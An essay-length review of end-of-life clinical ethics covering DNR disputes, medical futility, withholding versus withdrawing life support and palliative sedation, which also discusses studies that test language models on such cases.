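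The other two conflicts involve doctors directly. *Enhancing Expert Panel Discussions in Pediatric Palliative Care* (Almazyad, Aljofan and colleagues, 2023) includes an imaginary case of each, written for a conference in Riyadh. In the first, a nine-year-old has a severe brain infection and massive brain swelling. By the sixth day every specialist agrees that the damage is irreversible, but the parents refuse a DNR order. In the second, an eight-year-old with cystic fibrosis weighs 10 kg, and the team has turned him down for a lung transplant and for ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. His parents accept limits on treatment, but his primary physician insists on full resuscitation, hoping that intravenous feeding will add enough weight to reopen those options.

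The conference panel of intensive care doctors expected the physician to support his hope with evidence. They would ask him how many similar children he had seen gain that much weight, and bring in a second lung specialist. One panellist was willing to try the feeding but would not let it delay the conversation about the DNR order. The panel also thought that if medical opinion firmly favoured the order, doctors should recommend it, because listing it as one of several equal options would leave the parents to carry the decision alone.

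### What "futile" means

When doctors refuse a family's demand for resuscitation, they often call it futile. Hickman and Gangemi (2019), in *Going beyond "bad news"*, a surgical case report with a literature review, found no agreed definition, but most of the proposals fall under one of these headings:

- Strict, or physiological: the treatment will have no effect on the body. Antibiotics for a virus are an example, and so are chest compressions on a heart that has already stopped despite the highest doses of every drug that might restart it.
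- Quantitative: the treatment has a very small chance of benefiting the patient.
- Qualitative: the treatment may work, but the result lacks a purpose. Prince and colleagues' example is bowel surgery on a permanently unconscious patient, who would remain unaware even if the operation succeeded.

The best-known quantitative rule comes from Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen, who proposed in 1990 that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases. However, a treatment that works for 1% of patients would still fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and one that works for 3% would do so about 5% of the time. So the rule can show that a treatment rarely works, but doctors still have to decide how low a success rate makes it futile. Prince and colleagues call any such cut-off arbitrary, and add that a patient may reasonably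 want a very small chance when the alternative is certain death.

The records doctors use to estimate survival are also biased. Suppose that 200 patients arrive with the same condition, and 10% of them would survive with full treatment. Doctors think the outlook is hopeless and withdraw treatment from 160, who all die. Of the 40 who continue, four survive, so the hospital's records show a survival rate of 2%. The next doctor who consults those records will be more inclined to stop treatment. Prince and colleagues worry that software trained on such records would make this self-fulfilling prophecy worse, especially once its own predictions had shaped the outcomes it learned from.

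They suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example, counting only the 40 treated patients gives the true 10%. But doctors usually continue treatment for the patients who look strongest, so in a real hospital the corrected figure would probably be too high. The best evidence would come from places that treated nearly everyone, but a hospital can't assume its patients resemble the patients in those places.

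Qualitative futility depends on someone's view of which lives are worth prolonging. Hickman and Gangemi cite a study in which physicians underestimated their elderly outpatients' quality of life, and those who gave lower estimates tended to favour less treatment. Families misjudge too, and Prince and colleagues report that some push for treatment out of guilt, religious belief or unrealistic hope, even when the patient would not have wanted it.

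Estimates of how common futile care is depend heavily on the definition. Hickman and Gangemi cite estimates of 3.4% of patients in one study and 12.1% of end-of-life admissions at three Australian hospitals in another. The first study counted injured patients who died within seven days of discharge after a hospital stay of at least 14 days. Clinicians can't apply that definition while treating a patient, because it requires knowing when the patient died.

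Doctors sometimes say "futile" when they mean "too expensive". Julian Savulescu, a co-author of the futility review, has argued that cost is the strongest reason to stop treatment. He reasons that nobody can guarantee a treatment will fail and the alternative is death, so doctors should generally presume that treatment is in the patient's interest. But treatment can also do harm, and according to the review, a request for it may be unreasonable when significant harm is very likely and the chance of success is tiny. An ethicist would want the doctors to say which reason they are relying on, because a family that has heard only medical reasons can't respond to an argument about cost.

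### Why guidelines turned to procedure

In 2015 five American and European intensive care societies issued a joint statement that narrowed the use of "futile". As Hickman and Gangemi quote it, doctors should use the word only in the rare situations where a treatment cannot achieve its physiological goal. If a treatment has at least some chance of doing what the patient or family wants, but clinicians think other ethical considerations justify refusing it, they should call it "potentially inappropriate".

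The change makes it harder to present a value judgment as a technical finding. Doctors are better placed than families to judge whether compressions can restart a heart. But when compressions might restart the heart of a child who will never wake up, the doctor and the parents can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Medical expertise doesn't settle that disagreement, so the guidelines recommend a fair way of handling it.

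The American Medical Association recommends a five-step process of discussion and negotiation. According to Prince and colleagues, if those steps fail, the case goes to an ethics committee, then the hospital tries to transfer the patient, and only after that may doctors stop treatment. Laws on this last step differ. Texas lets doctors withdraw treatment they judge futile after consulting an ethics committee. Canada, according to the review, prohibits unilateral withdrawal of potentially life-sustaining treatment, and a substitute decision-maker or an independent board has the final say. A dispute with the same medical facts could therefore end differently in Texas and Canada.

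Critics say that a hospital committee just passes the decision from one set of doctors to another, with no outside review and no criteria to make decisions consistent. Better procedures, such as an independent board, would answer some of these serious complaints. There is some evidence that involving ethicists helps. Hickman and Gangemi describe a randomised trial in intensive care in which ethics consultations made no difference to overall mortality. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those with a consultation spent fewer days in intensive care and received less life-sustaining treatment, and most participants viewed the consultations favourably. If the mortality result is right, the consultations shortened the dying process for some patients without causing more deaths overall.

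An ethicist called about a family's demand for resuscitation will usually recommend that staff first check the prognosis, with a second opinion if the family doubts it. The next step is to find out what the family thinks a do-not-resuscitate order means and what they hope resuscitation will achieve. Staff and family then agree on what staff will do if the patient's heart stops in the meantime, and set a date to talk again. If the disagreement continues, the ethicist will usually suggest taking the case to the ethics committee, offering a transfer, and telling the family what the law allows each side to do next.

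### What models have done with these cases

No published study seems to score language models' answers to DNR or futility cases against those of trained ethicists. The nearest evidence comes from research that used models for other purposes.

Almazyad and colleagues come closest on subject matter, but they did not ask the model which side should prevail in either conflict. In March 2023, they gave ChatGPT with GPT-4 a one- or two-sentence outline of each case and had it write a fuller scenario. Four panellists then discussed the scenarios with an audience of about 70 for just under an hour. The researchers gave the model the transcript and asked for four to eight themes. It returned eight for each case, including communication with the family, trust among the professionals, religious belief in miracles, and the cost of care.

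None of the eight themes for the child with brain damage settles whether doctors should write the order. Expert panels do talk this way, and a list of where the parties agree and differ could be useful in a real dispute. Prince and colleagues propose a similar use for AI, in which it would draw up a table of common ground, factual errors and unrealistic expectations for both sides to work from. But Almazyad and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT "effectively facilitated" the resolution of DNR conflicts is much stronger than their evidence supports. The cases were imaginary, no panel worked without the model for comparison, several panellists were also authors, and the panellists and authors edited the themes before publication.

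The scenario that GPT-4 wrote is probably the more telling result. The researchers' outline said that the parents were "in denial and refusing DNR", and GPT-4 added that they were "insisting on continued aggressive treatment". Parents can refuse a DNR order and still accept limits on surgery or new drugs, and an ethicist would want to know whether these parents would. Because of the addition, the panel discussed a more extreme family than the researchers had described. One sentence in one scenario proves little about models in general, but it shows how a model could distort a dispute just by summarising it.

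Other researchers have tried to predict what a patient would want. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that 15 people trained to act as their proxy. The participants, aged 41 to 68, were recruited in Singapore for their personal or family experience of serious illness. They told the system their preferences, then went through five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), involving a treatable infection, incurable cancer, severe side effects of chemotherapy, a move to a nursing home, and a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagree. Participants and the system agreed on 86.7% of the decisions, which would be 65 out of 75.

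The system's agreement rate looks far better than that of relatives, since Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. But the comparison favors the system, because participants had stated their preferences to it just before it had to apply them. Relatives often have to work from memory of something the patient said years earlier, if the patient said anything at all. The system's rate also includes agreement by chance. If most people want CPR after an infection and few want it with weeks to live, a system that knew nothing about the participants could match many of their answers from the prognosis alone. The study compared the system's answers with each participant's own choice, so it measured whether the system could repeat a preference, not whether it could judge a conflict.

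A more ambitious version would work for patients who never stated a preference. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on text the patient wrote, then asking it what the patient would choose. They describe the idea as theoretical and say that, as far as they know, nobody has formally tested it. Earp also co-wrote the futility review, which assesses the predictor fairly optimistically.

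The review's argument depends on surrogates being poor judges of patients' preferences, and it slightly overstates how poor they are. It describes them as no better than chance, but in the studies it cites they were wrong in a third to a half of cases. On a yes/no question, only an error rate of one half is no better than chance.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the predictor has no good use. If the patient's e-mails contain a clear statement about resuscitation, the family can read it themselves, in context. If they don't, the model will produce something plausible based on what similar people prefer, and the family may mistake it for the patient's own view. I think this is mostly right. The hardest case for her argument is a patient who left thousands of messages, too many for a family to search, with only faint hints in them. Even then, software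 that found the relevant passages and showed them to the family would avoid much of the problem, because the family could see how faint the hints were.

### Prognosis and the judgment of worth

Prince and colleagues' review presents an argument and reports no new data. Its central distinction is between what the parties to a futility dispute could learn from software and what they would still have to decide.

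Software could plausibly make prognosis more accurate. The review cites machine-learning systems that predict whether defibrillation will succeed, how long palliative patients will live (from 48 hours of data), and the risk of death at 30 days, 90 days and one year for patients on ventilators. Researchers trained these specialised programs on clinical measurements, so the results don't show whether a chatbot can estimate survival from a written case, which is what a vignette study would test.

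Human estimates leave a lot of room for improvement. In the Swiss survey, only 26.0% of the professionals estimated survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital correctly, even with a 5% tolerance. Another 46.1% guessed too high and 27.9% too low. Someone who guesses too low may call CPR useless when it isn't, and someone who guesses too high may encourage a family to insist on it. (The question was about arrests in general, so the answers don't show how well the same people judge a particular patient.)

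Suppose a program reliably put a patient's chance of leaving hospital after CPR at 4%. Her son and her doctor might both accept that number but disagree about treatment. Her son might say that 4% is better than nothing, and her doctor might reply that 96 out of 100 patients like her would go through chest compressions and die anyway. According to the review, software can't choose the threshold below which a chance is too small to justify treatment. A hospital that has already agreed on a threshold could use the program to apply it more consistently.

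The same choice arises in the review's proposals for rationing. One is to rank patients by cost and separately by likelihood of success, then multiply the two ranks into a single index. Multiplying the ranks gives cost and success equal weight, which is a value judgment that a doctor reading the index would probably not notice.

Another proposal is to survey the local community and train a model to predict whether a family's request falls within the range of reasonable opinion. This could reveal when a doctor's views are unusual. It could also count against families whose beliefs are rare where they live, and some of the most bitter disputes involve those families.

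A program can also add a third side to a dispute if its prognosis matches neither the doctor's nor the family's. Prince and colleagues think a more accurate program could carry the most weight in hospitals that put medical opinion first, but would mainly give the doctor something to discuss with the family in hospitals that put the patient's preferences first. They want AI to be at least as accurate as the alternatives before anyone uses it in such disputes, but they don't consider accuracy enough and would leave the final decision to doctors or courts.

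### A yes/no question with a procedure for an answer

In the yes-or-no format that Mugu and colleagues used, the question about the nine-year-old with the brain infection would be whether the team should write a DNR order despite the parents' refusal.

An ethicist would first ask whether the child is brain-dead. Doctors would normally test for this after swelling this severe, and if the tests confirmed it, the law in most countries would treat the child as dead, so there would be no decision to make about resuscitation. If the child is not brain-dead, compressions might restart the heart, so CPR is not futile in the strict sense, and under the 2015 statement the doctors would call it potentially inappropriate. The ethicist would then recommend an outside neurological opinion, a meeting to explain that a DNR order leaves the ventilator on, and a second meeting a few days later. If the child's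 heart stopped before then, the staff would attempt resuscitation. If the parents still refused after a committee review and an attempt to find another hospital, the doctors might be allowed to write the order in some places but not in others.

Suppose also that five physicians have to answer the question for the study. They wouldn't write the order today, so most of them say no, and "no" becomes the reference answer. Here is how three possible answers from a model would fare:

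| Model's answer | Score | Compared with the ethicist's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, if an outside opinion, a committee review and an offer of transfer don't resolve it, and the law permits | Mismatch | The same procedure |
| No, because parents always have the last word | Match | Skips every step, and is wrong in Texas |
| Neither yet; get an outside opinion and meet the parents first | No usable answer | What the ethicist would do today |

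The first answer counts as an error although it contains the ethicist's whole plan, and the second counts as agreement although its reason would give the parents a veto that the procedure doesn't give them. In a study of 44 questions, a few cases like this could noticeably change the kappa score. They would also make a model look more or less inclined to defer to families than it is.

For VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each answer and record the choice. They told it to label an answer as a refusal if it made no recommendation, for instance because more information was needed. They left refusals out of the agreement figures, but only nine of the 6,000 answers were refusals.

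Chandak and colleagues also wrote their cases to rule out procedural compromises. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator after severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. Her parents want everything continued, and several clinicians think the burden on her is disproportionate. The case description specifies that a time-limited trial and a transfer "are not feasible on this timeline", and that hospital policy and state law permit either course. The team must place a new line and continue intensive care, or take her off the ventilator that day. This is a fair way to find out which value someone puts first when no compromise is available, but Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out information gathering, consultation and negotiation. A model could agree with most physicians on this case and still fail to suggest a time-limited trial to parents who had time for one.

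## Withdrawal of life support

Doctors who took the newborn in the VALUEPRISM case off her ventilator would be withdrawing a treatment. If the delivery-room team had decided not to put her on one, they would have withheld the same treatment, and she would probably have died two days earlier. In bioethics, the "equivalence thesis" is the claim that these two decisions are morally alike when everything else is the same. The thesis matters in practice because a doctor who thinks stopping a treatment is worse than not starting it has a reason to hesitate before starting.

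### Whether stopping is worse than not starting

The usual argument that withholding and withdrawing treatment are equivalent compares two patients who differ only by chance. Suppose two men with the same advanced lung disease have both refused ventilation in writing, and both collapse. One is on a hospital ward where the nurses know about his refusal, so nobody intubates him. The other is at home, and an ambulance crew who don't know about his refusal put him on a ventilator. Hardly anyone thinks the doctors should ventilate the man on the ward. The other man refused in the same words, and it would be odd if his refusal counted for less because the ambulance crew hadn't heard of it.

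Continuing life support is also a decision. Keeping a patient on a ventilator on the tenth day requires as good a reason as starting it on the first. If a refusal or a hopeless prognosis removes that reason, it does so whether or not the ventilator is already running.

Opponents reply that removing the tube is an act after which the patient may die within minutes, while a doctor who doesn't intubate has done nothing of the kind. Defenders often answer that the lung disease kills the patient either way. That answer is not enough, because the disease would also kill a patient who wanted to live if a stranger crept in and disconnected him, and everyone would call that killing. The doctor differs from the stranger because the patient has refused the ventilator or no longer benefits from it. Those reasons also allow a doctor not to start ventilation. So the thesis seems to survive this objection,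 but only for withdrawals made for such a reason.

A better objection is that people come to rely on what they already have. If two patients need the last ventilator, many people would give it to the one with the better chance, but would balk at taking it away from someone already using it. This objection has some force when hospitals ration machines, but much less when the patient never wanted the treatment or can't benefit from it.

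The phrase "everything else the same" also leaves out a practical difference. Doctors who withdraw a treatment have usually seen how the patient responded to it, while doctors who withhold it can only predict the response. If anything, that evidence should make withdrawal easier to justify.

### How clinicians divide

For *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (2026), Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues sent questions about critically ill children to 360 physicians in nine intensive care departments in 2024. Of the 55 who completed the survey, 89% agreed with the thesis that there is no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. But only 73% rejected the statement that withdrawing is more acceptable, and 78% rejected the reverse, so at least some of those who called the two equivalent must have been less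 sure when they had to compare them directly. The researchers suggest that there may be a psychological difference between losing something and never having had it.

The same doctors were more willing to override families by withdrawing treatment than by continuing it. About 73% thought it ethically acceptable to withdraw life-sustaining treatment when the child and the guardians both wanted it to continue, but only about a quarter thought it acceptable to continue when both wanted to stop. Swedish law makes the same distinction as ASBH's draft between refusing treatment and demanding it. Doctors in specialist children's units were more willing to continue against the family's wishes (38% agreed) than doctors in mixed units (92% disagreed). The groups had 30 and 24 doctors, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

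Ketchaikosol, Pinyopornpanish and colleagues (2024), in *Physicians' experiences and perceptions about withholding and withdrawal life-sustaining treatment*, surveyed all 655 physicians at Chiang Mai University Hospital in northern Thailand in 2022 and received 251 full replies. Of these respondents, 54.2% saw an ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. For patients with no real chance of recovering a meaningful life, 57.8% said they often or almost always withheld treatment, and 18.7% said they withdrew it that often.

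The survey also included a case. A 50-year-old man with chronic lung disease, who has needed a ventilator many times before, has a prolonged cardiac arrest. After 72 hours he is still in a deep coma and on the ventilator. Each physician chose a plan for him under three different assumptions about his family:

| Plan | No family and no directive | Family insists on stopping | Family insists on continuing |
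|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment, including CPR | 118 | 2 | 196 |
| Keep current treatment but rule out something further (CPR, dialysis, surgery or antibiotics) | 102 | 127 | 44 |
| Stop everything except the ventilator | 3 | 58 | 2 |
| Stop the ventilator | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Consult the ethics committee | 28 | 12 | 9 |

No doctor stopped the ventilator unless the family insisted. Even then, about half stopped nothing, and more doctors stopped fluids and the feeding tube but left the ventilator running than turned the ventilator off. This is what one would expect if doctors find withdrawing treatment harder to justify than withholding it, but it isn't proof, because ruling out dialysis and stopping a ventilator differ in more than timing.

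The two surveys are a poor basis for comparing Swedish and Thai ethics. The Swedish respondents were mostly senior intensive care doctors answering about children, and 85% of the people invited didn't reply. The Thai respondents came from every specialty, and more than half were interns or residents. Legal risk may also explain some of the difference. About a quarter of the Thai doctors with experience of limiting treatment said that doing so often or almost always exposed them to legal risk. A doctor who fears prosecution for withdrawing treatment but not for withholding it has a practical reason to treat the two differently, whatever their ethical view.

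### Early decisions after brain injury

When the prognosis is unclear, reluctance to stop treatment later can lead doctors to give up too soon. Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, describes how this happens after a severe brain injury. For the first few days the patient is unstable and will probably die quickly if doctors withhold or withdraw life support. Graham calls this period the window of opportunity, a term clinicians already use. It ends once the patient can breathe without a machine. If the patient then remains severely disabled in a way they would have found unacceptable, doctors have no ventilator to switch off, and the family may have to wait for an infection that can be left untreated. Families and doctors who fear this outcome choose to stop life support during the window.

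Decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment after severe brain injury often come before anyone can know how the patient would have done. Up to half come within 72 hours of admission. Graham cites a review of 189 patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale, a group that many doctors would consider nearly hopeless. Six months later, 13% had a good outcome, which in that study meant they could at least live independently.

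Another estimate that Graham uses comes from patients with brain injury after cardiac arrest. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues estimated that 26% of those whose life support doctors withdrew within 72 hours would otherwise have survived, and that 64% of those survivors would have recovered well enough to at least walk without help. That means about one in six patients whose treatment ended early would have recovered that well, or nearly 1,500 people a year in the United States. These figures are uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened to patients who died, but the problem would remain unless they were badly wrong.

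Doctors' predictions are part of the cause. Graham cites research in which physicians tended to be too pessimistic about recovery from brain injury. Doctors also disagree with one another. In a Canadian survey, 455 intensive care doctors, neurosurgeons and neurologists judged the one-year prognosis of the same imaginary patient. About a third expected an unfavourable outcome, a third did not, and a third were neutral, but 80% would have been uncomfortable recommending withdrawal.

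Practice also varies between hospitals. Across six Canadian trauma centres, the proportion of patients with withdrawal in the first three days ranged from 30.4% to 92.9%. Graham doesn't say which patients the percentages count. They are probably shares of the patients who had treatment withdrawn, not of all injured patients, because the Canadian study is also the source for the estimate that up to half of decisions come within 72 hours. On either reading, the hospital seems to have mattered, although differences between patients could explain some of the gap.

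This makes it hard to judge a model by comparing it with physicians. A model that matched the doctors in one of these hospitals could differ widely from those in another, and if a model recommended more treatment than the doctors did, the doctors might have been too pessimistic. To find out, researchers would need to know how patients fared, which is information a vignette can't provide.

Graham proposes treating aggressively at first, when the prognosis is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unclear, and withdrawing treatment, including artificial nutrition and hydration, once it becomes clear that the patient won't recover to a level they would accept. If nutrition and hydration had to continue, patients who had come off the ventilator would still be kept alive in a condition they wouldn't accept, and fear of that outcome would continue to drive early decisions to withdraw treatment.

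The plan depends on doctors and families stopping treatment when they planned to. The Thai figures suggest that many doctors wouldn't, and a family that has watched someone survive for three months may find stopping harder than on the second day. The prognosis may also never become certain. Graham gives the chance of recovery for adults in a vegetative state after a severe head injury as 33% in the first three months, 13% between three and six months, and 6% between six and twelve. Someone has to decide how low the chance must be before treatment stops, and the family and doctors may disagree. Still, only a mistaken decision to continue can be corrected later, though with some added suffering.

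### What moves intensivists' decisions

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, inferred doctors' reasons for continuing or withdrawing life support from their choices, rather than asking for the reasons directly. They gave 36 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals (26 intensivists and ten trainees in intensive care) the same 25 imaginary patients. For each patient, the doctor chose to continue life support, to continue it as a one-week trial, or to withdraw it.

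A panel of intensivists had first listed the facts they thought mattered, and the researchers settled on 12. In a pilot the cases were short stories, but the doctors preferred a plain list of the facts, so the final cases looked like filled-in checklists, with no diagnosis.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the 900 choices. It works much like VALUEPRISM's, except that the weights belong to clinical facts and not to ethical principles. The model gives continuing and the trial each a score, with withdrawal fixed at zero, and each fact raises or lowers the scores. The table shows how far the five heaviest facts could move them, from the best value in the experiment to the worst:

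| Fact | Range tested | Change in score for continuing | Change in score for a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 to 85 | −5.6 | −2.9 |
| Patient or family values | Future physical disability possibly acceptable, or most likely unacceptable | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Expected lung impairment | None to severe | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| Expected heart impairment | None to severe | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| Frailty on admission | Lowest to highest of three bands | −2.2 | −0.6 |

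The predicted share of doctors choosing each option is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the total for all three options. One example is a 70-year-old woman who is slightly frail and isn't improving after some time in intensive care. Her suffering is limited, her life expectancy before admission was one to five years, and she will probably be left with mild heart impairment, moderate lung impairment and some neurological disability. Her kidneys are fine and she won't need a feeding tube. If she might accept the disability, continuing scores about 1.36, a trial about 1.04 and withdrawal 0. The model then predicts that 50% of the doctors would continue, 37% would choose a trial and 13% would withdraw. If she would most likely find the disability unacceptable, the scores for continuing and a trial fall to −1.92 and −0.90, and the predictions become 9%, 26% and 64%.

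So one line on the form changes the majority choice among doctors from continuing treatment to allowing the patient to die. This is roughly what the order of authority requires, which is encouraging. But the form's heading is "patient or family values", so the experiment can't distinguish doctors who follow the patient's wishes from those who follow the family's.

Age had the largest effect partly because the experiment tested such a wide range of ages. Each additional 15 years lowers the score for continuing treatment by 1.85, so the line about the patient's values has about the same effect as a 27-year difference in age. Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more, because it describes the patient's condition better than age does. They suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit and age to decide how long to continue treatment. An ethicist would want to ask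 about this use of age, since age alone doesn't show how patients feel about their lives.

Two findings surprised the researchers. The expected length of further intensive care had no clear effect, although the panel had predicted one. Neurological impairment mattered less than heart or lung impairment, perhaps because doctors look to the patient's values to judge whether a neurological outcome is acceptable. Trainees gave frailty much more weight than intensivists did, but only ten trainees took part.

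The doctors' choices were also hard to predict. On average, the model gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. (This average is a geometric mean calculated from the published fit.) Thoral and colleagues call the fit good, and it is by the usual standards for such models. Much of the variation in the doctors' choices must still come from facts other than the 12 in the study, differences between doctors, or chance. The study leaves out things that matter in real intensive care, such as earlier family meetings, religious belief and how the patient changes over several days. It covers two hospitals, both in the Netherlands, where the law lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile.

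The study involved no language model, despite its title. The researchers built a web page that shows a doctor what percentage of colleagues would choose each option for a given patient. They published their code and the doctors' answers, so someone could run the same 25 forms through a language model and see whether it gives age as much weight as the doctors did. The comparison group would be intensivists, who are not necessarily trained in ethics.

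### The newborn on the ventilator

The newborn in the VALUEPRISM case has never been able to form wishes, so her parents would normally decide for her according to her best interests. They want everything continued. According to the vignette, she is stable on moderate ventilator support, with no infection or uncontrolled bleeding. She could survive, possibly with severe disability and lasting dependence on medical care, but 48 hours after birth the team can't tell how severe any disability would be. Ventilation has already required frequent blood tests and suctioning, and continuing it would add a constant infusion of sedatives and opioids.

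The uncertainty is a reason to continue life support, at least on Graham's reasoning, and so is the parents' request. Clinicians who favour extubation can answer that the burdens of treatment are certain and immediate, while the benefit is a guess. They could add that the opportunity to withdraw life support may pass if she learns to breathe without the ventilator. However, Graham's evidence comes largely from adults, and newborn brains may recover differently.

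A human panel might well be split. In the Swedish survey, most doctors thought overriding the guardians could be acceptable, but the survey excluded newborn intensive care units, and calling a decision acceptable is weaker than recommending it.

Chandak and colleagues include the newborn's case but not the votes on it, so the paper doesn't show whether the 12 models chose to keep her on the ventilator more often than the 25 physicians did. Anyone could count the votes from the raw answers in the released data, but one case would be weak evidence of a general leaning. If 15 of the 25 physicians chose to continue, for example, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A count across all the life-support cases would be more informative, provided that the researcher first marked which option in each case meant more treatment.

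The value profiles can't fill the gap, because predicting a model's choice for the newborn from its profile requires knowing how each option was tagged, and the right tags are disputable. Chandak and colleagues define an option that violates autonomy as one that overrides the patient's expressed preferences or capacity to decide. A newborn has neither, so on a strict reading autonomy is neutral here. An annotator who treated the parents' wishes as the newborn's would instead tag extubation as a violation, and a model that kept her on the ventilator would be credited with respecting autonomy when it had deferred to the family. The physicians who tagged the cases a second time often disagreed in the same way.

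### What two options leave out

VALUEPRISM excludes middle courses by design. One criterion for its drafts was that there should be "no obvious third option or compromise".

The Amsterdam doctors could choose a trial, and the statistical model predicts that 37% would do so for the 70-year-old in the example. If a test offered only continuing or withdrawing treatment, those doctors would have to pick one, and the share who continued could be anywhere from 50% to 87%. If she would find the disability unacceptable, the share who withdrew could range from 64% to 91%. A gap of that size between a language model and a panel of doctors might come entirely from how each handled the missing trial option, rather than from different views on continuing or stopping treatment.

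Doctors favored trials most in cases between the extremes, where continuing indefinitely seemed too much and stopping at once seemed too early. Thoral and colleagues interpret this as doctors using trials to manage uncertainty.

The options also don't include gathering more information. The newborn's doctors could repeat the ultrasound in a few days, ask a neurologist from another hospital to look at the images, or find out whether the new line could go in with lighter sedation. Any of these might change the balance between burden and benefit, but a model gets no credit for suggesting them.

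The parents' request might also change after another meeting. They might agree, for instance, to continue ventilation without attempting resuscitation if her heart stopped. The Thai survey offered several plans between full treatment and turning off the ventilator. When the man in the coma had no family, 133 of the 251 physicians chose one of these plans or asked for an ethics consultation, and 197 did so when his family wanted to stop treatment.

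VALUEPRISM also cannot show whether a model treats withholding and withdrawing treatment alike. The natural test is a pair of cases that differ only in whether the patient is already on a ventilator or about to go on one. A model with omission bias judges harm from acting more severely than the same harm from not acting, so it would recommend against treatment more often when the patient is not yet on the ventilator. But the researchers rejected any draft that was too similar to a case they had already accepted, so they would almost certainly have rejected the second case in such a pair.

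Researchers running the paired test would need to word the cases carefully, because real withdrawals usually come with more information about how the patient has responded. If the second case mentioned a week without improvement, a different answer would be reasonable. The researchers would also need to choose whose views to score the model against. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would agree with nine in ten of the Swedish respondents but fewer than half of the Thai ones.

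## Palliative sedation and the boundary with assisted dying

Doctors may use palliative sedation before taking a conscious patient off a ventilator, so that she doesn't feel herself suffocate. To a relative at the bedside, this can look much like euthanasia, in which a doctor gives a lethal drug at the patient's request, or assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the drug herself. Most legal systems permit palliative sedation and forbid the other two, so a model that confuses them could give badly wrong advice by treating lawful sedation as illegal or an illegal act as lawful.

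### What counts as palliative sedation

*Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024) updates the association's 2009 framework. The revision used a Delphi procedure, in which experts rate draft statements, comment on them, and rate the revised versions. Sixty-six experts completed the first round and 59 the second, and all 42 final statements reached at least 80% agreement. About two thirds of the panel were physicians, and only six were ethicists. Nearly all came from Europe, and none gave their faith as Muslim, so the agreement may not extend far beyond people like those on the panel.

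Under the revised definition, palliative sedation is the monitored and proportional use of drugs intended to reduce consciousness, with the aim of relieving refractory suffering in patients with life-limiting disease.

Suffering is *refractory* when no other method is likely to bring enough relief in an acceptable time without unacceptable side effects. Clinicians judge whether other treatments could work, and the patient judges whether the suffering is tolerable. If the patient can't take part, a representative makes that judgment. Surges and colleagues strongly recommend calling in specialists if there is doubt that the team has considered every option.

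Sedation must be proportional to the suffering. Doctors look for the lowest dose that gives adequate relief and try to keep the patient able to talk to people for as long as possible. Under this framework, putting someone with moderate symptoms into deep sleep is not palliative sedation, even if the doctor means well.

A doctor who gives palliative sedation intends to bring relief. According to *Family members' experiences of palliative sedation*, a 2026 review, sedation differs from euthanasia and assisted dying because there is no intent to end life.

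Suffering can also be existential, such as despair or a loss of meaning, and the revised framework recognises this more broadly than the old one did. It is much harder to show that this kind of suffering is refractory, because it can change quickly and people sometimes adapt to it. The other treatments have few side effects, so there is less reason to give up on them early. The patient may also be far from death. Surges and colleagues therefore want palliative care experts to assess the psychological, social and spiritual sides of the suffering before anyone calls it refractory.

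The first framework included a warning to doctors against using sedation badly, and the panel added a warning against withholding it unwisely. A human or AI adviser can therefore fail a dying patient by being too reluctant to recommend sedation.

### Depth, duration and fluids

*Report on palliative sedation medication usage* classifies sedation by depth (light or deep) and by length (intermittent or continuous). These are separate choices, so a patient can be sedated lightly but continuously, or deeply for a single night.

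Intermittent sedation suits earlier stages of an illness. A man might sleep through the two days his new pain treatment takes to work, and an exhausted patient might need a rest from her symptoms. Both would then wake up. The debate is about continuous deep sedation, which usually lasts until death. This form also dominates the research, and EAPC's literature search found only one study of intermittent sedation. Except in emergencies at the very end of life, Surges and colleagues recommend a planned interruption of sedation whenever possible, so that the team can ask the patient how things are.

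The decision to stop food and fluids is separate from the decision to sedate. A deeply sedated patient can't drink, so staff have to decide whether to give fluids through a drip, and either choice is compatible with sedation. The order of authority applies here as it does to any life-sustaining treatment. The patient may have refused a drip, or it may no longer do any good. A team that stops fluids only because the patient is now asleep hasn't considered whether either reason applies.

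Separating the decision about fluids from the decision to sedate is part of why the revised framework sets no limit on life expectancy. Going without fluids probably makes little difference to when a patient with hours to live dies, but continuous deep sedation without fluids would kill a patient with two months to live long before her disease did. If the team decides about fluids separately, a patient with months left can be sedated for a night or a week without anyone having decided that she should die.

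### Double effect and the trouble with intention

Doctors sometimes expect that a sedative will shorten a patient's life a little. The traditional defence is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
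3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

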